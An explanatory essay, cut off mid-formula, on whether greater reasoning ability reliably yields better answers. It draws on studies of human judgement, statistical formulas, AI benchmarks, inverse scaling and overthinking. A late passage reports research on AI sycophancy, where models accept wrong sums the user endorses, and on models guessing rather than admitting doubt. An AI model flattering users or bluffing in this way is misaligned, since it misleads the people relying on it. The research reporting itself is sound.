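The difference came from politics. Numeracy helped participants find the right answer when it fitted their politics, but helped little when it didn't. Among highly numerate participants, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics fitted the wrong one. Among less numerate participants, the gap was 25 points.

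Kahan and colleagues attribute this to motive, which they say determines whether people use their ability. If the quick reading of the table offends someone's politics, they look again, and a numerate person can then find the mistake. If the quick reading is welcome, even numerate people stop there. The experiment describes a kind of question on which greater ability went largely unused. It doesn't show that greater ability makes answers worse, because the numerate participants didn't do clearly worse than the less numerate on any version.

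The design doesn't separate motive from expectation, though. People also check a calculation when its result surprises them. Someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime might re-examine a table that seems to show otherwise, with no wish to protect a political identity, and that would produce the same results.

The evidence that numeracy widens the political gap is also uncertain. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been small. Nurse and Grant (2019), in *I'll See It When I Believe It*, reported motivated numeracy in perceptions of climate change risk. But in a Swedish experiment on refugees and crime, Lind and colleagues (2018) found that people misread unwelcome data and that more numerate people did so less. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study with its analysis fixed in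 advance, did not reproduce the original finding.

Ballarini and Sloman had earlier reported a failed replication while testing a way to reduce bias. In a 2017 post, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. The evidence that politics distorts how people read numbers is better than the evidence that numerical skill makes the distortion worse. Either effect is a reason to ask whether the stronger reasoner has a stake in the answer.

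### Formulas against experts

Simple formulas are a more serious problem for the claim. Mellers and colleagues note that people's intuitive predictions are often worse than those of simple statistical models, in fields from graduate admissions to parole. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or return to prison. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

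Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, repeated the comparison with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were clearly more accurate in eight, and the remaining 65 were close. In most of those eight, the professionals had information that the formula lacked. The professionals' experience made little difference.

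By the broad definition, such a formula is a very weak reasoner. It answers only one question, while the clinician can also take a history, read a scan and explain the diagnosis to the family. Yet on that one question, the clinician usually does no better than the formula and often does worse.

One possible defence of the claim is that the clinicians and the formula didn't have the same information. Researchers usually fit a formula to hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, which few clinicians have seen laid out together. The formula would then be partly what Hall calls a database-expert, and its success would fall outside the claim.

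Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reported a result that this defence can't explain. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic, based on the patient's personality test scores. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, not to the true diagnoses, to find the weight that the psychologist seemed to give each score. Although each formula was derived only from a psychologist's own judgements, it was on average more accurate than that psychologist.

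Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, went further by giving every cue the same weight, after putting the cues on a common scale and deciding whether each counted for or against the outcome. The table compares his results with the judges' in four data sets. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, which psychologists call validity.

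| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the last row, an admissions committee rated applicants to a psychology department, and the outcome was the teaching staff's opinion of them a few years later. Adding up an applicant's test scores, grades and quality of college with equal weights predicted that opinion much better than the committee did. Equal weighting also beat the fitted formula in three of the four rows, because it avoids the errors that come from fitting weights to the accidents of a small sample.

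People still had to know that grades matter and that higher ones are better. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant cues but bad at combining them.

### Why a judge loses to a model of the judge

People are less consistent than formulas, which give the same answer whenever they get the same file. A psychologist may judge two patients with identical scores differently because one came in late in the day or just after a more severe case.

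Suppose a psychologist has an implicit policy, a set of weights that would have a validity of 0.5 if applied perfectly. Her actual judgements correlate 0.8 with that policy, and her departures from it are random. Write $M$ for the policy's prediction, $e$ for the departure and $J$ for her judgement, all measured in standard deviations from their averages. Then

$$J = 0.8M + 0.6e,$$

where 0.6 is the weight that gives $J$ a standard deviation of one, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. If $Y$ is the outcome, the validity of her judgement is

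$$\operatorname{corr}(J,Y)=0.8\operatorname{corr}(M,Y)+0.6\operatorname{corr}(e,Y).$$

Random departures are uncorrelated with the outcome, so the second term is zero and her validity is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A model of her judgements recovers the policy without the departures and has a validity of 0.5, so it outperforms her without using any information she lacks.

If her departures from the model correlate with the outcome by $c$, the equation gives her a validity of $0.4+0.6c$, which exceeds the model's 0.5 only if $c$ is more than about 0.17. With a correlation of 0.1, she would have noticed something real about the patients, but her departures would also contain so much noise that her validity would be only 0.46.

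Averaging repeated judgements also reduces the effect of random slips. If she judged each file four times, without remembering her earlier answers, and the slips were independent, the average of the four would have a validity of 0.47. But no amount of averaging would correct a mistake in her policy, and a model of her judgements would contain the same mistake. This is why the fitted formula in the first row of the table did so much better than the model of the judge.

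### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to always following a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. You would be right to ignore the formula, which omits broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

In this example, the person has information that the formula lacks. The broken leg is also a plain fact, and its implication is clear without a theory of the professor's personality. Meehl worried that clinicians would treat too many cases as exceptions like this one. On a yes/no question, overriding a formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases you override.

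Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 200 errors involve a broken leg. A clinician who overrides the formula in only those ten cases is right 810 times. If she also overrides it in 90 ordinary cases that strike her as special, she turns about 73 right answers into wrong ones and corrects only about 17. She is then right about 755 times, fewer than the 800 she would get by never overriding the formula.

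Early studies of overrides found this kind of loss. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe an experiment by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A decision rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Without the rule, experienced clinicians working from the same data got 58% right and inexperienced ones 63%. When the clinicians could also see the rule's answer, the figures rose to 75% and 68%, still lower than if they had copied the rule.

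A similar pattern appears in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. Those who did so more often, given similar applicants, hired workers who left sooner.

Overrides work better when people know something specific. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped most, probably because staff made them for a definite reason such as a planned promotion. Small adjustments often made forecasts less accurate. Many upward ones did too, which suggests wishful thinking.

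People also differ in how well they override formulas. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could depart from a statistical risk score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so a ban on all overrides would have lost the benefit of what they knew.

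### Whether the formula refutes the claim

Goldberg's psychologists were more capable than his equations by any general measure and worked from the same test scores, but they were less accurate on average across a whole class of well-posed questions. This result refutes any version of the claim in which broad ability guarantees a better answer on every class of questions.

Calling the formula the more capable reasoner for diagnosing psychosis would only make it true by definition that greater intelligence reliably improves answers. But it does point to the right evidence, which is how each reasoner has done on similar questions. Someone choosing between two answers needs that record, and can use general ability as a substitute when the record is missing.

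How well general ability predicts accuracy depends on the task. It accounted for a third of the variation in accuracy on the logic problems but only about 5% among the tournament forecasters. Kahneman and Klein, whom Mellers and colleagues cite, argue that skill develops only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people get practice in it. A very intelligent clinician who seldom learns what became of her patients may never have had the chance to correct how she weighs the evidence.

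When two reasoners are close in accuracy, it takes a long record to tell which is better. Suppose a formula is right 75% of the time and an expert 70%, with independent errors. After 100 shared cases, the expert still has about a one in four chance of being level or ahead. After 1,000 cases, the chance is below 1%. Few people choosing between two answers have 1,000 past cases to compare, and the shorter the record, the more weight they have to put on general ability.

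## Checking the record of AI models

AI models allow a cleaner test of the claim than people do. Researchers can give dozens of models the same prompt as many times as they like, without earlier attempts affecting later ones. The models still have somewhat different information, because their training data differ.

More capable models give better answers across broad sets of questions. But no model is best on every kind of question, and on some, greater capability or longer reasoning makes errors worse.

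### One number for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks to place models on a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 167, the highest so far. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows its statistics from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve,

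$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score rises. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 126 should score 8%, a model at 150 should score 50%, and a model at 167 should score 85%. With a slope of 0.3, the same three models should score about 0.1%, 50% and 99%. Epoch AI fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark, which turns an index value back into expected scores.

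Scores rise with the index partly because the index is calculated from them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. So the correlation isn't independent evidence that capability improves answers. A fairer test would be to calculate the index from 40 of the 41 benchmarks and see how well it predicts scores on the one left out.

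*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the statistical model, assumes that all capabilities and difficulties can be placed on a single numerical scale. This assumption would have failed if skill at coding and mathematics had been unrelated among AI models, because no single number could then predict both.

Critics doubt that one scale is enough. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that it measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, and gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Like general ability in people, the index is a substitute to use when there is no record on similar questions.

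### Where the leading model trails

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains a clear exception. Its table compares Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and a model from Google's lighter Flash line.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96.0% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
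| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 | 58.7 |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. If both models answered all of them, a 7.8-point gap is more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A difference in information is a better explanation for the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra. "With tools" means that a model can search the web and run code. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain about as large as the whole gap between Fable and Astra. Fable may have searched better, or had better search tools, without reasoning better from the same facts.

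The last row of the table is another composite index, on which Fable scored higher than Astra. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, revised it on 7 September, and the two models then tied at 53. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored seven points lower than Fable on the earlier version but higher than Fable on both GPQA Diamond and DeepSWE.

A new model can also do worse than the one it replaces. In results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra rated about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, a set of economically valuable tasks, although it scored 59% to Sol's 40% on a test of command-line work. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 45-point gap means Sol would win about 56% of them. This result is weaker evidence against the claim because judging which of two pieces of work is better is less clear-cut than checking an answer.

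### Larger models and tempting answers

Some early evidence suggested that larger models did worse on certain questions because they had learned more from people. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models including GPT-3 on 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. A larger model is better at predicting what people write, which includes the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

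*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse, and collected 11. In one, the model must give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines it as 462. The right answer is 4, but a model trained on thousands of examples of the usual value may answer 3. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) attributes such results to models using extra capacity for counterproductive habits, such as imitating undesirable patterns in the training text.

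Even larger models partly reversed the trend. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Accuracy still fell with size on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes another reversal, on a task about bets. The task is to decide whether someone was right to take a bet that had good odds but lost. Successive models had increasingly based their answers on the result, but GPT-4 based its answers on the odds.

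A U-shaped curve would make sense if small models don't detect the tempting pattern, medium-sized ones follow it, and large ones follow the instruction that overrides it. Accuracy on these questions would then fall from small to medium-sized models and rise from medium-sized to large ones, so whether the claim appeared true would depend on which sizes were compared.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. This reasoning usually improves the answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort, using the same logic prompts about which things are in front of or behind others. Accuracy was 20.6 points higher with low effort than with no reasoning.

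Gema and colleagues looked for questions on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In an example from the Alignment Forum version of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, and that a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The model must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. When the distraction was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. In their written reasoning, the models often reached the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

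Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding 8 or 16 examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

Long reasoning may sometimes result from a model getting stuck rather than cause its errors. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, the researchers sampled five answers to each question from DeepSeek R1 and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. A critic on the paper's LessWrong page objected that this controls for the difficulty of the question but not for whether the model got stuck on that attempt. R1's large fall in accuracy didn't appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, which supports the objection. Claude Opus 4's did, so getting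 stuck can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also designed these questions to mislead. On standard arithmetic tests, they found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Accuracy also mostly stayed high on tasks from the earlier prize, which suggests that extra size and extra reasoning cause different mistakes.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more general pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of a model's reasoning, peaks, and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length shrinks as models become more capable.

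The size of the fall is hard to measure. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut off six open models' reasoning at many points and sampled 16 answers at each. Accuracy after the full reasoning was on average 9 percentage points lower than at the best earlier cutoff. But they picked the best cutoff after seeing the results, which inflates the gap. If a model were right half the time at each of ten cutoffs, so that length made no difference, the highest-scoring cutoff would still beat the last one by about 19 percentage points on average, with 16 answers at each. The finding that most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged is more robust.

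### Whether newer models still overthink

On realistic tasks, the newest models mostly gain from more reasoning. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tested models on company data work and reported these mean scores at each level of effort:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
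| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell, and by less than a point. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which set its plan for testing effort in advance, also found gains for Astra and the Claude 5.5 models. On its control tasks, these models' scores for stating a range around an answer improved at every setting, so they weren't simply giving wider ranges to be safe.

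Results on computer-use tasks were more mixed. *CLASHarness* (2026) ran ten models on the same tasks at different levels of effort. Four did clearly better at high effort than at low, and five showed no clear change. At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 63 tasks it had solved at low effort and solved no new ones. Each run was limited to 20 steps, which may explain the drop. The related Gemini 3.7 Flash hit the limit in 3% of runs at low effort and 41% at high.

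These results show that a general warning against long reasoning, based on models from 2025, is out of date. They leave open whether new models would pass the fruit test, because real work seldom contains riddles meant to distract.

Effort can also change which of two models is better. In the *Argo-Bench* table, Astra is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort and nearly eight points behind at extra-high. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), which covers words such as "here" and "this" whose meaning depends on context, reports a more extreme case. GPT-5.2 scored 0.942 at its highest effort but 0.156 with reasoning switched off, below the 0.307 that the smaller GPT-5-mini scored at its weakest setting. In this paper too, three increases in effort lowered accuracy, for Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models.

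A fair comparison needs to run the models at the same effort level, or at least report the level used for each. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) repeated its comparison of three leading models at the highest effort level they all offered. They ranked in the same order, scoring 95.2%, 94.9% and 94.2%.

A model's average score can also rise while it does worse on some tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents often fail at high effort on some tasks they solved at low effort, even when they solve more in total. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, since the same model at the same setting doesn't always give the same answer.

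### Errors that people also make

A model that learns from human writing might also learn human fallacies. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They used the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning, which predicts when people will make particular mistakes. According to this theory, people treat a statement with several possibilities as a question and the next piece of information as its answer. They then drop possibilities too early.

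In one of their examples, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. When asked whether it follows that Mary has an ace, about 60% of people say yes. It doesn't follow, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack, and Sally could have a king by coincidence. People forget this second possibility because the king fits the first so well.

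*Humans in Humans Out* (2023), an earlier study by Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, found that the theory predicted the errors of larger GPT models better than those of smaller ones. Richardson and colleagues extended the test to 38 models from several companies. They used a program to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They measured capability by Chatbot Arena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

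Human-like fallacies made up a larger share of the stronger models' wrong answers (a rank correlation of 0.36), but Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between capability and the overall rate of fallacies. The share can rise even when the number of such fallacies falls. For example, if a weaker model makes 60 errors, 24 of them human-like, and a stronger one makes 40, 20 of them human-like, the share rises from 40% to 50%.

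Accuracy also had no correlation with capability (0.004), which is a bigger problem for the claim. The average model was right 41% of the time. On this class of well-posed questions, knowing which of two models had the higher rating would not have helped anyone choose between their answers.

The result has limits. The researchers chose problems that people should tend to get wrong, and capped the reasoning models at 2,400 tokens (word fragments) of thinking, which may have held back the strongest models. The best model got 92% right, so AI could solve most of the problems in 2025. Arena votes may favour answers that people find natural, including mistaken ones, although the link with human-like errors also held for 19 models ranked by training compute. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may have changed since.

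Reversing the order of the premises, which doesn't change what logically follows from them, removed a significant share of the fallacies in most of the models. Anyone with a question of this kind can reverse the premises and see whether the answer changes.

### Bias and inconsistency

As with a psychologist who judges the same file several times, asking a model again helps only with errors that vary between attempts. If the right answer to a yes/no question is yes, the average squared error of a model's stated probability $q$ splits into

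$$E[(1-q)^2]=(1-\bar q)^2+E[(q-\bar q)^2],$$

where $\bar q$ is its average answer. The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which measures inconsistency. A model that always says 40% has an error of 0.36, all of it bias. A model that says 90% half the time and 30% the other half has an average answer of 60% and an error of 0.25, of which 0.16 is bias and 0.09 inconsistency. Averaging many of its answers would bring the error down to 0.16 but no lower.

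In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split on science questions, general knowledge and programming, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. To see what happens as capability grows, they compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on general knowledge questions grouped by difficulty. The larger models were more accurate in every group. Inconsistency made up a smaller share of their error on the easy questions but tended to make up a larger share on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy.

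Bias therefore seems to shrink faster than inconsistency on hard questions. This helps anyone who can ask the same question several times. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

When a model in the study reasoned for longer than usual on a question, its errors were also much less consistent, though its accuracy was about the same. Unusually long reasoning is therefore a reason to ask the question again. The commercial models in the study date from 2025, and the Qwen3 models are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in systems like Astra.

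### What a model says and what it can work out

A model may also give a worse answer than it could have worked out, because training rewarded something other than accuracy. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common training and testing methods reward guessing in this way.

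They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and the model that is 20% sure should expect to lose 2.2 points by guessing.

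Accuracy alone can hide the difference between answering wrongly and declining to answer. OpenAI's 2025 summary of that paper compares two models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. A small version of GPT-5 was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, and declined to answer the rest. The older model has higher accuracy, but its answers are much less trustworthy.

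Newer models may guess less, though the public evidence is thin. OpenAI reports hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own internal test. However, the accompanying text discusses false claims the models make about their own abilities, not guesses about the world.

Training can also reward agreement, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. The resulting habit of telling users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. Perez and colleagues (2022) found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models were more sycophantic. Their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's stated view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research.

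Those are matters of opinion, but *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2023) reports the same behaviour in arithmetic. Models rejected plainly wrong additions when the prompt gave no opinion, so they could evidently do the sums, but they often accepted the same additions when the user claimed to agree with them. Extra training on simple artificial examples reduced the problem, so it isn't an inevitable result of greater capability.

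If a prompt used to compare two models includes the user's own guess, it tests resistance to suggestion as well as reasoning. It is better to leave the guess out and ask for a probability, which can show how uncertain the model is.

### How to check a class of questions

The first step is to give both models the same prompt and tools, with matched effort, because small differences in set-up can affect scores. Epoch AI attributes differences between its scores and other published ones to evaluation settings that testers often don't report, such as the prompt and the amount of randomness in the answers.

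The test also needs enough questions. *Reveree* (2026), a test of software reverse engineering, reports that Claude Opus did steadily worse as effort rose, with scores of 0.517, 0.483 and 0.448. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29. If the test had 29 tasks, the whole decline amounts to two fewer successes, which could easily be chance.

Using the same questions for both models makes a test more sensitive, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Let $\delta$ be the difference in accuracy, $d$ the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, and $n$ the number of questions. The standard error of the difference is

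$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose one model gets 80% of 400 questions right and another gets 75%. On 50 questions only the first is right, and on 30 only the second is. Comparing the models question by question gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 9.4 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give an interval of about −0.8 to 10.8, which includes zero. With only 100 questions and the same percentages, even the question-by-question interval would include zero.

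Repeating each question reduces the noise from models answering differently each time. Epoch AI, for example, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and shows a margin of one standard error around the average. That margin covers the true value only about two-thirds of the time, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide. Sixteen runs on 30 questions show precisely how a model does on those 30, but asking 480 different questions once each gives a much better estimate of how it will do on a new one.

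Evaluators should then split the results into the subclasses that matter to the user, such as rare and common diseases, or questions with and without irrelevant details. But small subclasses have wide margins of error. In the example above, the margin for a subclass of 40 questions would be about 14 points either way. And if two models are equally good on 20 subclasses, on average one subclass will still show a "significant" difference at the 95% level by chance. An exception found this way needs a second test on new questions before anyone relies on it.

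## Testing whether the weaker answer adds anything

Even when a long record shows which of two reasoners is more accurate, ignoring the other's answer can be a mistake, because some mixture of the two answers may be better than either. The claim that greater intelligence reliably improves answers can still be true in such a case, since the stronger reasoner may still give the better answer of the two.

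Suppose two analysts estimate the cost of repairing bridges. The stronger one typically misses by £1 million and the weaker one by £2 million. If their errors are unrelated, moving the stronger estimate a fifth of the way towards the weaker one reduces its squared error by 20% on average. But if the weaker analyst makes all of the stronger one's mistakes and adds some unrelated ones, any move towards the weaker estimate increases the squared error on average. The weaker analyst is equally accurate in both cases, so we can't decide whether to keep the second estimate from accuracy alone.

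### Where an improvement can come from

The weaker analyst may have evidence that the stronger one lacks. Perhaps she walked under the bridge and saw rust that isn't in the engineers' report. An improvement that comes from extra evidence falls outside the claim, but it still matters to whoever is paying for the bridge. The best response is usually to tell the stronger analyst about the rust and ask again, much as Elga advised for the forecaster who didn't know about the cloud seeding.

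The analysts may also make different mistakes with the same evidence. If one misreads the price of steel and the other forgets the scaffolding, each gets right the item that the other gets wrong. Neither knows about their own mistake, so they have no new fact to tell each other. Comparing their calculations might expose the mistakes, and averaging their estimates might partly cancel them.

Finally, the weaker analyst may have done work that the stronger one skipped, such as simulating the load on every beam. The simulation uses only figures from the shared report, but its result is still new information to anyone who hasn't run it.

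An ideal reasoner could gain only from new evidence, but real reasoners can gain in all of these ways.

### Work the stronger reasoner has not done

The data processing inequality implies that the load simulation can't add to the information in the engineers' report. But the inequality applies to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a particular reasoner can do with the data.

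Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods open to a reasoner. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ be the lowest expected log loss that any of those methods can reach after seeing the data $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ the lowest without seeing them. The usable information that $X$ carries about $Y$ is the difference,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ includes every possible method, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With fewer methods, a calculation can create usable information. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. All four combinations of switch positions are equally common, and a reasoner can only add up points for each switch. No choice of points predicts the lamp better than a coin toss, so the positions contain no usable information for this reasoner. If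 someone else writes down whether the switches differ, the same reasoner can predict the lamp perfectly. The note adds nothing that wasn't already in the positions, but it raises the usable information from zero to the full 0.69 nats.

Xu and colleagues' main example is decryption. In RSA, a common encryption scheme, anyone may know the public key, which includes the product of two large primes. With unlimited computing power, you could find the primes and read any message, so the encrypted text contains as much information as the plain text. But for a person trying to predict something from the encrypted text, its usable information is close to zero.

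Suppose a mathematician and a clerk both have an encrypted message that reveals whether an attack will come on Monday, along with the public key, which is too short to be secure. The mathematician, who would answer almost any other question better, looks at the message and puts the chance of an attack at 50%. The clerk runs a factoring program over the weekend, decrypts the message and learns the answer. They had the same data, but the mathematician's Brier score is 0.25 and the clerk's is 0. The mathematician can quickly check the clerk's two primes by multiplying them.

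The definition also supports a modest version of the claim that doesn't assume an ideal reasoner. Xu and colleagues prove that adding methods to $\mathcal V$ never raises the lowest loss it can reach. So if the stronger reasoner can do everything the weaker one can, its best possible answers are at least as good on average. But its actual answers may be worse than its best ones, and a stronger reasoner can seldom do everything a weaker one can. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers that its far more capable owner can't multiply in her head.

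Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further by separating what a reasoner with limited time can learn from what will still look random to it. They consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. Finzi and colleagues call its value at the minimum the epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), which measures the structure that the reasoner can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures the randomness that remains.

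Encryption again shows how much this measure can differ from ordinary information. A secure generator can stretch a random 256-bit key into a million bits. Those bits contain at most 256 bits of information by the ordinary measure, but to an observer with realistic computing power and no key, they contain nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no structure.

Finzi and colleagues also tested language models on cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and its two neighbours'. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They soon learned rule 15 completely, which produces a simple repeating pattern, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, they kept improving as they got more computing power.

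More work of the same kind therefore helps on some problems but not others, and a different kind of work can help far more. There are only 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, so a short program written to search for one could test them all on the training examples, find rule 30, and predict every new case exactly. The program is a much weaker reasoner than a language model by any broad measure, but only its answer would be useful here.

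### The best weights for two estimates

When there is no new fact or calculation to hand over, the remaining option is to mix the two answers. Whether this helps depends on three numbers. Let $s$ be the typical size of the stronger reasoner's error, $w$ the typical size of the weaker one's, and $r$ their error correlation. ("Typical size" here means the root of the average squared error.) Assume that neither reasoner is too high or too low on average. If you put a weight of $k$ on the weaker estimate and $1-k$ on the stronger, the expected squared error of the mixture is

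$$(1-k)^2s^2+k^2w^2+2k(1-k)rsw.$$

With $k=0$ this is $s^2$, the stronger reasoner's own squared error. As $k$ rises from zero, the expression starts to change at a rate of $2s(rw-s)$. A small weight on the weaker estimate therefore reduces the error only if $rw$ is less than $s$, or

$$r<\frac{s}{w}.$$

The best weight is the one at which the rate of change reaches zero,

$$k=\frac{s^2-rsw}{s^2+w^2-2rsw},$$

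and the squared error is then

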